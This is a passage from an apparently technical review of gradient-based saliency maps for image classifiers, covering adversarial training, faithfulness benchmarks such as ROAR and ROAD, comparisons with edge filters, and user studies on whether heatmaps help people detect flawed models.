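The relation is looser in deep networks. It holds for ReLU networks without bias terms (constants that each unit adds to its input) if we estimate the distance from a linear approximation and use the gradient of the difference between the top logit and the nearest competing logit. Biases weaken the relation. When Etmann and colleagues varied the strength of a gradient penalty, the median alignment rose with the median robustness on ImageNet, but on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

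They also warn against equating alignment with interpretability, partly because alignment depends on how the software encodes the pixels. A high alignment score doesn't show that the network uses what the map contains, since guided backpropagation maps align better with the image in untrained networks than in trained ones.

A second account is based on the idea that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, the image manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, argue that adversarial training keeps the gradient close to this surface. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports that, on every task, adversarial training raised the fraction of the gradient that points along the surface. Shah and colleagues object to part of the 2019 argument because it relies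 on a two-dimensional example that doesn't generalise to higher dimensions.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a reason why training would have this effect even though its penalty treats all directions alike. Suppose the two pixels of every training image are equal, so every image has the form $(t, t)$. The weights (3, −1) and (1, 1) then both give an output of $2t$ on every image, because their difference, (2, −2), adds nothing to the output. A penalty on the squared weights is 10 for (3, −1) and 2 for (1, 1), so training removes the extra (2, −2) and leaves a gradient of (1, 1), which points along the data. Training keeps the sensitivity to changes within the data, because removing it would make the predictions worse.

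They call the resulting property off-manifold robustness and prove that, for very small noise, it is equivalent to having gradients that lie along the manifold. They add that the relevant surface is narrower than the image manifold and contains only the signal, the part of the image that depends on the class. For example, a perfect classifier of cats and dogs would have no gradient on a background unrelated to the label.

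Their experiments support much of this. On CIFAR-10, stronger robustness training first made ResNet-18 networks less sensitive to changes that lead off the manifold, while barely affecting their sensitivity to changes along it. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate training strengths. They also added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distraction. Compared with an ordinary network, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter relative to noise on the digit.

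The measure of "natural-looking" is less convincing as evidence for the signal part of the theory. Srinivas and colleagues compared each gradient with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to make noisy pictures more realistic. A diffusion model has to get the background right too, so resembling its output doesn't show that a gradient ignores the background. The researchers acknowledge that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for a perfect classifier and that they have not rigorously proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness.

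A recent measurement is some evidence against the manifold accounts. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation among natural images with those of a network's perceptual manifold, roughly the set of images that the network assigns to a class. The overlap was no better than chance for ordinary networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones. This suggests that robust networks have learned much less about how natural images vary than one would guess from their pictures. This comparison doesn't measure gradients, however, so the gradient at a real photograph could still follow the manifold.

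The remaining explanation, and the most troubling for anyone who uses saliency maps, is that a classifier's probabilities don't determine its logit gradients, as Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out in 2020. If we add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, the softmax cancels it and the probabilities stay the same, but every logit's gradient changes by $\nabla g$. If $g$ were the one-layer network from the start of this section, multiplied by a large number, every class would get a gradient map full of edges, and the classifier would still make the same predictions.

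So why do the gradients of real networks have any sensible structure? Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, suggest that a classifier contains an implicit density model, an estimate of how likely each image is within a class. If we read $e^{S_c(x)}$ as an unnormalised probability of seeing image $x$ together with class $c$, and all classes are equally common, then

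$$\nabla_x S_c(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid c)$$

On this reading, the gradient points towards images more typical of the class. It has more structure when the implicit model more closely resembles the real distribution of images.

To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with terms that improved or damaged the implicit model. They then generated images by following each network's gradient and had a separate classifier label them. The classifier was right for 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 16% from the damaged one, 73% from the improved one and 80% from one with a gradient penalty. The gradient maps of the last two networks also looked much clearer, while the damaged network had the noisiest maps. Yet the damaged network classified real images more accurately than the improved one, at 74.9% against 72.2%, so a network with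 clearer gradient maps is evidently not always a better classifier.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that it is best to avoid logit gradients for interpretation, which seems a little too strong. The shared function $g$ cancels in the difference between two logits, so the gradient of the cat logit minus the dog logit avoids this problem. The trick also shows that this could happen to a network, but not that ordinary training causes it.

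These accounts overlap, because a gradient can resemble the image, lie along the manifold and point towards typical members of the class at the same time. The experiments don't clearly favour any one account. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) offers a simpler description, in which robust networks mainly use features that small changes can't destroy. But it notes that alignment with human perception still needs a rigorous definition.

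### More faithful, or only better looking?

Shah and colleagues also tested real photographs. They ranked the pixels of every image by gradient and made two new datasets, one keeping only the top-ranked pixels and the other only the bottom-ranked. They then trained a new network on each. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. A random ranking scores zero on average.

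For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative when less than 40% of the pixels were kept, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores. With 20% of the pixels kept, three other architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 points after adversarial training.

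This is good evidence that robust gradients find informative pixels. It is less certain that the original network used those pixels, because the test assumes that the new network learns the same features. Shah and colleagues compared the gradients with random rankings and with linear models, but not with an edge filter, which might also have scored well.

An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret gives some reason to worry about this. They deleted the pixels that a gradient ranked as least important and measured how well the ordinary network still classified the images. The gradients of the improved and penalised networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradient did. Their maps probably succeeded because they contained better information about the images, since a map made from one network can hardly owe its success to the peculiarities of another.

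BlockMNIST is stronger evidence for the robust gradients because we know which part of each image determines the label. The square had plenty of edges, but the robust networks' gradients did not highlight them.

Adversarial training doesn't always produce clean maps. *Smaller is Better* (2025), which compares training methods on traffic signs, reports noisy maps from adversarially trained networks and cleaner ones from pruned networks, which have had some of their weights removed. But *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the usual pattern for face recognition, with the gradients of adversarially trained networks tracing the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. That paper studies attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a network, and the networks with clearer gradients are generally more vulnerable to these attacks. This fits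 the idea that such gradients contain information about what a class looks like, which is useful to an attacker but is not the same as a reason for a decision.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured what adversarial training costs. They scored sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly everything. They also measured how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits when the image changes slightly, where lower is better. The table gives the values for gradient maps after ordinary training and after adversarial training:

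| | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 → 79.9 | 90.9 → 80.5 | 96.3 → 70.8 |
| Sparsity | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Change relative to logits | 11.03 → 13.12 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 2.74 → 2.88 |

The maps became sparser, but they also changed more for a given change in the logits. Blurring the feature maps inside the network during adversarial training partly reversed that increase. In a study, 65 participants found the maps from the blurred networks more sufficient and more trustworthy. These judgments concern plausibility, but Bhusal and colleagues also report no loss of faithfulness in a separate deletion test.

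The drop in accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, shows that adversarial training produces a different classifier. Its gradient may be a more faithful explanation of its own predictions, but a hospital that uses an ordinary network can't use the adversarially trained network's map to explain the ordinary network's predictions.

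## Does a saliency map score better than an edge filter?

If a saliency map contains information about the classifier, it should rank the pixels that matter higher than an edge filter does. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested this on three large collections of photographs.

### Remove and retrain

Their benchmark is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They trained a ResNet-50 classifier and made a saliency map for every training and test image. In each image they replaced the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 90%, with the average colour. They then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy is a better score, because it means that replacing those pixels removed more of the information about the class.

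Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that a score can drop only because the altered images differ from the training images, and the retraining addresses this problem. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell to 0.5%, while a retrained one reached 63.5%.

Hooker and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each condition. They used two controls, a random ranking and the Sobel filter, and expected any saliency method to beat both. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, in percent, with 90% of the pixels removed. Food 101 contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap photographs of birds.

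| Ranking used | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact images) | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Sobel | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than Sobel, which itself did worse than chance. Results were slightly more mixed when fewer pixels were removed. With 50% removed, guided backpropagation beat Sobel on all three datasets, but by less than two percentage points.

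SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than both controls. Like SmoothGrad, they make maps for several noisy copies of the image, 15 in this case. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The table shows the versions based on the gradient. The two methods are close relatives, since

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \mathrm{Var}(g) + (\mathbb{E}[g])^2$$

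and they agree when the average gradient $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is small. Ordinary SmoothGrad left the Food 101 accuracy at 83.1%, almost as high as with intact images.

### Both ends of the ranking

The basic methods do poorly partly because their scores are signed. Removing the top 90% of pixels in a signed ranking leaves the 10% with the most negative scores. The classifier is very sensitive to a pixel with a large negative gradient, so this procedure can leave some of the most important pixels in place.

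The benchmark's reverse test supports this explanation. It keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, so a higher accuracy is better. On ImageNet, we can compare the top 10% of each ranking with the bottom 10%:

| Ranking used | Only the top 10% left | Only the bottom 10% left |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.0 | 70.4 |
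| Sobel | 65.8 | 65.9 |

The pixels at the two ends of the ranking were about equally useful, and both sets were more useful than a random 10% of the pixels, which gave about 63.5%. So the basic maps did pick out informative pixels, but placed them at both ends of the ranking. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which moves the large negative ones to the top, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. They would presumably have beaten Sobel too, at least with 90% of the pixels removed. The two ends of the Sobel ranking were also about equally useful, which may mean that the benchmark ranked the filter's signed output and left half of the strong edges in place.

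The well-known finding that basic saliency maps do no better than an edge filter applies to signed rankings. People often look at absolute values instead, and that comparison is less unfavorable to saliency maps.

### What retraining can hide

As in the test by Shah and colleagues, the retrained network may not use the same features as the original. Suppose either the ears or the tail is enough to identify a cat, and the original classifier uses only the ears. A faithful map highlights the ears. When the ears are removed, the retrained network learns to use the tail, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score.

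Photographs have a lot of this redundancy, which is probably why a network trained on a random tenth of the pixels can still do so well.

Hooker and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy is still informative, because the removed pixels were then very likely useful to the original model. They tested the procedure on artificial data in which only four of each example's 16 numbers carried information about the label. When they reversed the true ranking, ROAR correctly showed no loss of accuracy until 75% of the numbers were gone. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. This is a fair defence of retraining, but it doesn't resolve the cat example, because high accuracy can mean either that the map is wrong or that the image contains the same information elsewhere.

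### The shape of the hole

The removed region can itself reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good saliency map highlights the object, so the benchmark removes it. The retrained network can still tell the classes apart by checking which side the hole is on, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

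They separate this effect from the rest with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the benchmark is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would add for someone who already had the altered image. If a constant colour fills the holes, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

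To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on the masks alone, without pixel values. The masks came from integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and variants of both. The best classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

This matters a lot for an edge-shaped mask. On the strip 10, 10, 10, 60, 60, 60, the Sobel filter ranks the two middle pixels highest. Replacing them with the average, 35, gives 10, 10, 35, 35, 60, 60, which marks the edge in grey. In a photograph, the same replacement would trace the bird's outline in a colour the new network can easily detect, and the outline may be enough to recognise the species. Rong and colleagues did not test an edge filter, but this kind of leakage probably explains part of the poor scores of both Sobel and guided backpropagation.

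It also offers a second explanation for the symmetry between the two ends of the ranking. A leaky mask raises accuracy whether the benchmark removes the top-ranked pixels or keeps them, so it makes a method look bad in the removal test and good in the retention test.

Rong and colleagues found this pattern. With a constant fill, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients was the worst of four variants when they removed the most important pixels first, and the best when they removed the least important first. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the methods' rankings under the two removal orders was −0.01.

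To fix this, they make the missing pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are both missing, the software solves for them together. The correlation between the two removal orders then rose to 0.61. Retraining also no longer made much difference to the ranking of methods, so they dropped it, which cut the computing time by about 99%. They call the resulting benchmark ROAD, for "remove and debias".

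Thin lines are still a problem. If we ignore the noise, interpolation turns the strip into 10, 10, 26.7, 43.3, 60, 60. The grey marks are gone, but the step is still there as a ramp. A narrow gap can be filled in well from the neighbouring pixels, so removing an edge-shaped region loses less information than removing a patch of the same area.

ROAD's consistency may not carry over to other settings either. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* tested ROAD on a wider range of models and datasets and found it no more consistent than simple baselines.

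### Why blurry maps do well

If thin masks are at a disadvantage, solid ones should have an advantage. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two model-free ways of removing pixels from CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. One removed scattered random pixels and the other removed a single rectangle at a random position. These are the retrained networks' accuracies, in percent:

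| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One random rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

The rectangle contains no information about any classifier, but by ROAR's standard it is an excellent explanation. With 90% removed, it scores 5.3%, about the same as the best result on Birdsnap, 5.2%, from VarGrad based on guided backpropagation.

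Song and colleagues then blurred existing saliency maps. Blurring uses neither the image nor the classifier, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the classifier to the map. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, three removal fractions and nine kinds of map, including the squared Sobel output. It improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

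They also proved that a map can improve its score while losing all its information about the model. Suppose an image has two independent pixels and the label equals the first one. For half of the models, the map highlights pixel 1, and for the other half it highlights pixel 2, so removing the highlighted pixel destroys the label only half of the time. If every map highlighted pixel 1 instead, the maps would contain no information about the models, but removing the highlighted pixel would destroy the label every time.

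Without any extra blurring, methods with smoother masks also tended to have lower retrained accuracy. A linear fit on smoothness alone explained 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction removed.

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. This casts doubt on the two methods' success, because removing a whole bird will lower a retrained network's accuracy whether or not the original classifier relied on the whole bird.

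Shape is unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy. Removing 30% of the pixels using SmoothGrad-Squared based on guided backpropagation cut Birdsnap accuracy from 66.7% to 24.1%, a proportionally bigger fall than the random rectangle seems to have caused on CUB-200. Finding the object evidently helps, but photographers tend to put birds in the middle of the frame, so a fixed blur in the centre, like the one Mahendran and Vedaldi used, might cover most of them without a model. A blob of the same size and smoothness, or a blurred edge map, would be a fairer control for SmoothGrad-Squared than Sobel's thin lines, which are too easy to beat.

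Several later benchmarks include edge filters, mainly on data where researchers know which pixels matter. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) compares sixteen saliency methods with four model-free ones, including the Sobel filter and the Laplace filter, which marks where the slope of the brightness changes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same two filters. It notes that they had outperformed more advanced methods on data with suppressor variables, which are inputs that don't predict the label themselves but help a model cancel noise in other inputs. *Feature salience* (2026) compares five saliency methods with the Laplace filter and, in some analyses, with the raw image used as its own explanation.

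### Deletion and insertion

Most evaluations of a new method take less computation than ROAR and use the original classifier. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) describe the two usual tests in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*. The deletion test removes regions from the highest score down, much as Samek and colleagues did, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, and lower is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring regions first, so higher is better.

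For example, suppose the probability is 1 for the full image and falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as we remove each quarter of the pixels. The deletion score is 0.30. If a random ranking gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, its score is 0.55, so the map does better than chance.

Such scores mean little without a control. Jeanneret and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.57 on ImageNet for the maps built into their own network, compared with 0.49 for Grad-CAM on the same network. They raise the worry about edge detectors and run a randomisation test, but they don't run the insertion test on a random ranking or an edge filter, so we don't know how much of the 0.57 a model-free map would get.

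*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods in these tests also depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* gives an example from breast MRI. When the replacement was a value far darker than anything in the test images, Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.347 and the random ranking's was 0.355, so the map looked almost worthless. The classifier was a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, so the experimenters could also make it skip the removed patches. Grad-CAM then scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. The dark filling had apparently disrupted the classifier so much that the order of removal hardly mattered, so an edge filter tested with that filling would have looked about as good as Grad-CAM.

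### A leaf and a hand

Two papers from 2026 show how researchers now address the concern that saliency maps may just trace edges. Both present a small convolutional network, explain it with Grad-CAM, and check whether the maps follow contours when the network's weights are random. They also use deletion and insertion tests to compare the maps with a random ranking.

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, classify diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. In the first stage of their network, Grad-CAM responds along the outlines and veins of the leaves, so the final map could have reproduced these contours. But when they randomised the classifier head and the last stage, the map became nearly uniform and showed no trace of the leaf. They conclude that the highlighted regions depend on the learned weights and not on the edges in the image.

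In the deletion test, by contrast, removing the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM or a variant called Grad-CAM++ lowered the classifier's confidence less than removing pixels at random. Averaged over 200 images, the scores were 0.356 for Grad-CAM, 0.340 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.225 for random removal, where a lower score means a larger drop in confidence.

These results don't contradict each other, because a map can depend on the weights without highlighting the pixels that the prediction depends on most. If we flipped every Grad-CAM map from left to right, they would still change with the weights and pass the randomisation test, but they would highlight the wrong side of the leaf.

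Mandal and colleagues offer an explanation more favourable to the heatmaps. The leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so removing one compact region still leaves the classifier enough evidence. Random removal damages the texture everywhere. If a diseased leaf were divided into nine patches, any one of which was enough for a confident diagnosis, deleting whole patches in the order of a heatmap would leave the diagnosis intact until the ninth was gone. But deleting a fifth of the pixels at random would speckle all nine, and the classifier might not recognise any of them.

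This is plausible, but it also weakens the paper's more favourable evidence. In the insertion test, the two maps scored 0.932 and 0.925, against 0.902 for random, and Mandal and colleagues take this to mean that the highlighted region is sufficient for the prediction. But if any patch of diseased leaf is enough, restoring any compact patch would quickly restore the model's confidence. The maps' small lead could therefore come from their compact shape rather than their position. Deleting and restoring randomly placed blobs of the same shape would show whether it does.

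The results in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* are more convincing. The paper's Grad-CAM maps also passed the randomisation test, and they beat random removal in the deletion test. In the insertion test they scored 0.888, compared with 0.605 for random insertion. A signing hand takes up a small part of the frame and nothing else in the picture can replace it, so a compact map has to be in the right place to do well in both tests.

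Neither paper ranked pixels with an edge filter. On the leaf images, an edge filter might have been hard to beat in the deletion test, because removing edges all over the leaf would damage much of its texture, as random removal did.

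## Why did people looking at heatmaps miss the problem?

Between 2013 and 2017, the researchers who developed saliency methods judged them mostly by looking at the maps. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, calls this a major limitation because interpreting the maps is subjective and is typically done by the people who developed the method.

### Sharper pictures counted as progress

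In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used DeconvNet to look for faults in AlexNet. The pictures of its second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when a filter samples an image too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first layer's filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and moved them two pixels at a time instead of four. The new pictures were cleaner and the network classified better, which independently supported the visual judgment.

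They also checked whether DeconvNet's pictures showed what a feature map responded to. In three photographs, they slid a grey square across the image and recorded how strongly a feature map responded. The response fell when the square covered the structure that DeconvNet had drawn, and they took this as validation of their other pictures. This is decent evidence about what activates a feature map, but the same photographs show that what activates a feature map doesn't explain the classification. In one, the strongest feature map responded to text on a car, while the classifier depended most on the wheel. In another, it responded to faces, while the classifier depended on a dog.

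A year later, Springenberg and colleagues argued for guided backpropagation because its images were sharper and cleaner than DeconvNet's. They did not test whether the sharp lines depended on training. This was reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted to reconstruct the part of an image that activates a neuron, and a reconstruction should look like the image. That resemblance became a problem when people used the same pictures to explain classifications.

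In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues wrote that no ground truth existed for saliency maps, so they followed five earlier papers in judging them by eye. One criterion was "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from the gradient and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but was prone to failure on images with uniform backgrounds.

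Visual coherence measures plausibility, so judging maps by it can penalise a faithful one. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful map highlights the snow and looks incoherent, while an edge map that traces the wolf looks fine.

Judging by eye also influenced the methods' settings. Smilkov and colleagues found that 10% to 20% noise gave a good balance between sharpness and preserving the structure of the original image. Anyone who tunes or chooses methods this way will tend to end up with maps that look like the photograph, without intending to. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues similarly complained that saliency methods were "often guided by visual appeal on image data".

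### An outline in the middle of the picture

Photographers usually put their subject in the centre and focus on it. Suppose a bird fills 30% of the frame but contains 75% of the total edge strength because the background is blurred. An edge map then puts 75% of its brightness on the bird, 2.5 times the bird's share of the area, so to a viewer the map looks as if it was made by detecting the bird.

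A lesion in a scan can have the same effect. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows maps from several class-specific methods for one malignant breast MRI, and all of them highlight the lesion. But over the whole test set, the methods' deletion scores ranged from 0.336 for the best to 0.447 for the worst, compared with 0.512 for a random ranking. A radiologist looking at the maps for that scan would have had little reason to prefer the best method to the worst.

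### The viewer already knows the answer

A viewer usually sees the photograph, the label and the map together, and already has an idea of what a husky looks like. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) models viewers as comparing a saliency map with the map they imagine for each possible label. To measure these imagined maps, the researchers asked participants to draw around the regions they thought important for a given label, and averaged the drawings. Other participants saw the same 89 images, with or without a saliency map, and guessed which of two labels an AI had chosen.

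If people do read maps this way, a map helps only when they would imagine different maps for different labels. Most people would probably circle the same animal for "husky" as for "wolf", so an outline of the animal would seem to support whichever label they had just seen.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured how easily explanations persuade people. It tested four methods with nearly 1,000 participants. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to patches from the training images. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence in the prediction. Participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

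In the other task, participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the class names so participants couldn't answer from their own knowledge. In one example from the paper, participants were right only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the explanations contained some useful information, but not much. Participants still preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it was 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate.

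These results extend beyond edge-like maps. Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test, so a map can depend on the model and still make a wrong answer look right. Hiding the class names also makes the task harder than ordinary use, where someone who saw a photograph of a dog labelled "flute" wouldn't need a heatmap to spot the mistake.

### The missing control pictures

A viewer who sees a saliency map on its own has nothing to compare it with. The obvious comparisons are maps of the same photograph from an untrained network, from an edge filter, or for another class. These are easy to make, but the early papers rarely showed them.

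Zeiler and Fergus came close to showing an untrained network. One of their figures shows selected features after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 passes through the training data. The upper layers took 40 to 50 passes to develop. A column for the network before training would have shown how much of each picture didn't depend on learning, but the comparison would also have needed a fixed photograph. Their figure shows whichever training image activated the feature most, and this image sometimes changed between columns. Nie and colleagues made this comparison in 2018, using maps from a VGG-16 with random weights.

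The best-known comparison between classes is in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. It shows a photograph of a husky with two saliency maps, one meant as evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look much the same, so they show where the network responds to the image but not why it prefers one label to the other. Someone who sees only the husky map could miss this, because it highlights the dog and so seems to explain the classification.

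One photograph can't show how common this is. The flute map might be faithful in a limited sense, since the dog's face could strongly affect the flute score by lowering it. A map that shows only the strength of an effect would highlight the face for both classes, but it would do little to explain why the network chose "husky".

Smilkov and colleagues had already compared maps for different classes in 2017. For photographs that contained two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they made a gradient map for each class, scaled both maps to the same range and subtracted one from the other. If the maps depend on the class, the two animals should appear in different colours. SmoothGrad separated the objects best and guided backpropagation worst. They listed the poor result for guided backpropagation as an open question. In hindsight it was a strong clue, but they also praised the method's sharpness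 in the same paper.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* measures how much the class matters by averaging each method's maps over all classes and repeating the deletion test. Averaging raised Grad-CAM's score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to that of the random ranking, so much of its success came from information about the class. For a version of GMAR, which combines gradients with a transformer's attention weights, averaging only changed the score from 0.445 to 0.444. The averaged maps also treat negative gradients differently, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the class, but a viewer of GMAR maps evidently gains very little by knowing which class they are for.

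### What the display adds

Smilkov and colleagues found that taking the absolute value of the gradient gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest that if a classifier recognises a ball by its contrast with the background, brightening the ball raises the score when the background is dark and lowers it when the background is bright, so only the size of the gradient is consistent between photographs. This argument is sensible, but taking absolute values also gives two networks with opposite gradients identical heatmaps.

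Capping has a large effect too. Suppose a map contains one pixel with a score of 100 and others with scores of 8, 6, 4 and 2. If we divide every score by the largest, the others have a brightness of at most 0.08 and look black. If we first cap the scores at 8, their brightness becomes 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and any shape they form becomes visible. That shape was already in the scores, but the cap hides that one pixel's score was more than ten times as high as any other.

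Many heatmaps are also printed as a transparent layer over the photograph, which brings the image back directly. Let the displayed picture be $D = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)M$, where $x$ is the photograph, $M$ is the map and $\lambda$ is the photograph's share. Take two maps that are unrelated to the photograph and to each other, and suppose the photograph and both maps have the same contrast. The correlation between the two displayed pictures is then

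$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2}$$

Suppose two unrelated heatmaps are each overlaid on the same photograph of a bird. If the photograph and the maps are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the two blended pictures is 0.5 when photograph and map have equal shares, and 0.84 when the photograph's share is 70%. Both pictures show a clear bird, although neither map does. The colours still differ, so a careful reader can separate the layers, but at a quick glance the maps seem to agree.

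### Would you sell this model?

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could use saliency maps to spot a defective model. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of the participants reported experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for customers.

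One network was sound. Another had learned to rely on backgrounds, because in its training images every beagle stood in a canyon, every pug on a highway, and so on. These were the average ratings:

| Maps shown | Sound network | Network relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With integrated gradients, participants rated the defective network slightly higher than the sound one. The other maps seem to have helped, and for every method a majority said that the defective network's maps did not highlight what they expected. But the test photographs also had the artificial backgrounds, which alone may have made participants suspicious. The study had no group without maps, so it could not separate the effect of the maps from that of the backgrounds.

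Participants rejected the other defective models much more firmly: a network trained on random labels, one with a randomised final layer, and a sound network applied to breeds it had never seen. All three gave wrong predictions, and participants mainly cited these as their reason. That was sensible, since a pug labelled "Newfoundland" is better evidence of a fault than any heatmap, but it means the maps contributed little in the cases where people did best.

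Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the model's predictions in a task less familiar to them than identifying dog breeds. They also left out guided backpropagation, because they used randomisation tests to choose which methods to show. We therefore can't learn from this study how people would have judged the most edge-like maps.

### Looking for a cue nobody has mentioned

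In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. It included the control group that the earlier study lacked, which saw only predictions. The researchers warned some participants that the model might rely on a shortcut. The others received no warning. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user chooses, and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives median ratings on the same five-point scale:

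| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, SmoothGrad lowered the rating of the reliant model from 4 to 3. The difference was statistically significant, but a 3 means that the typical participant was undecided. A warning didn't lower the SmoothGrad rating any further. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the model.

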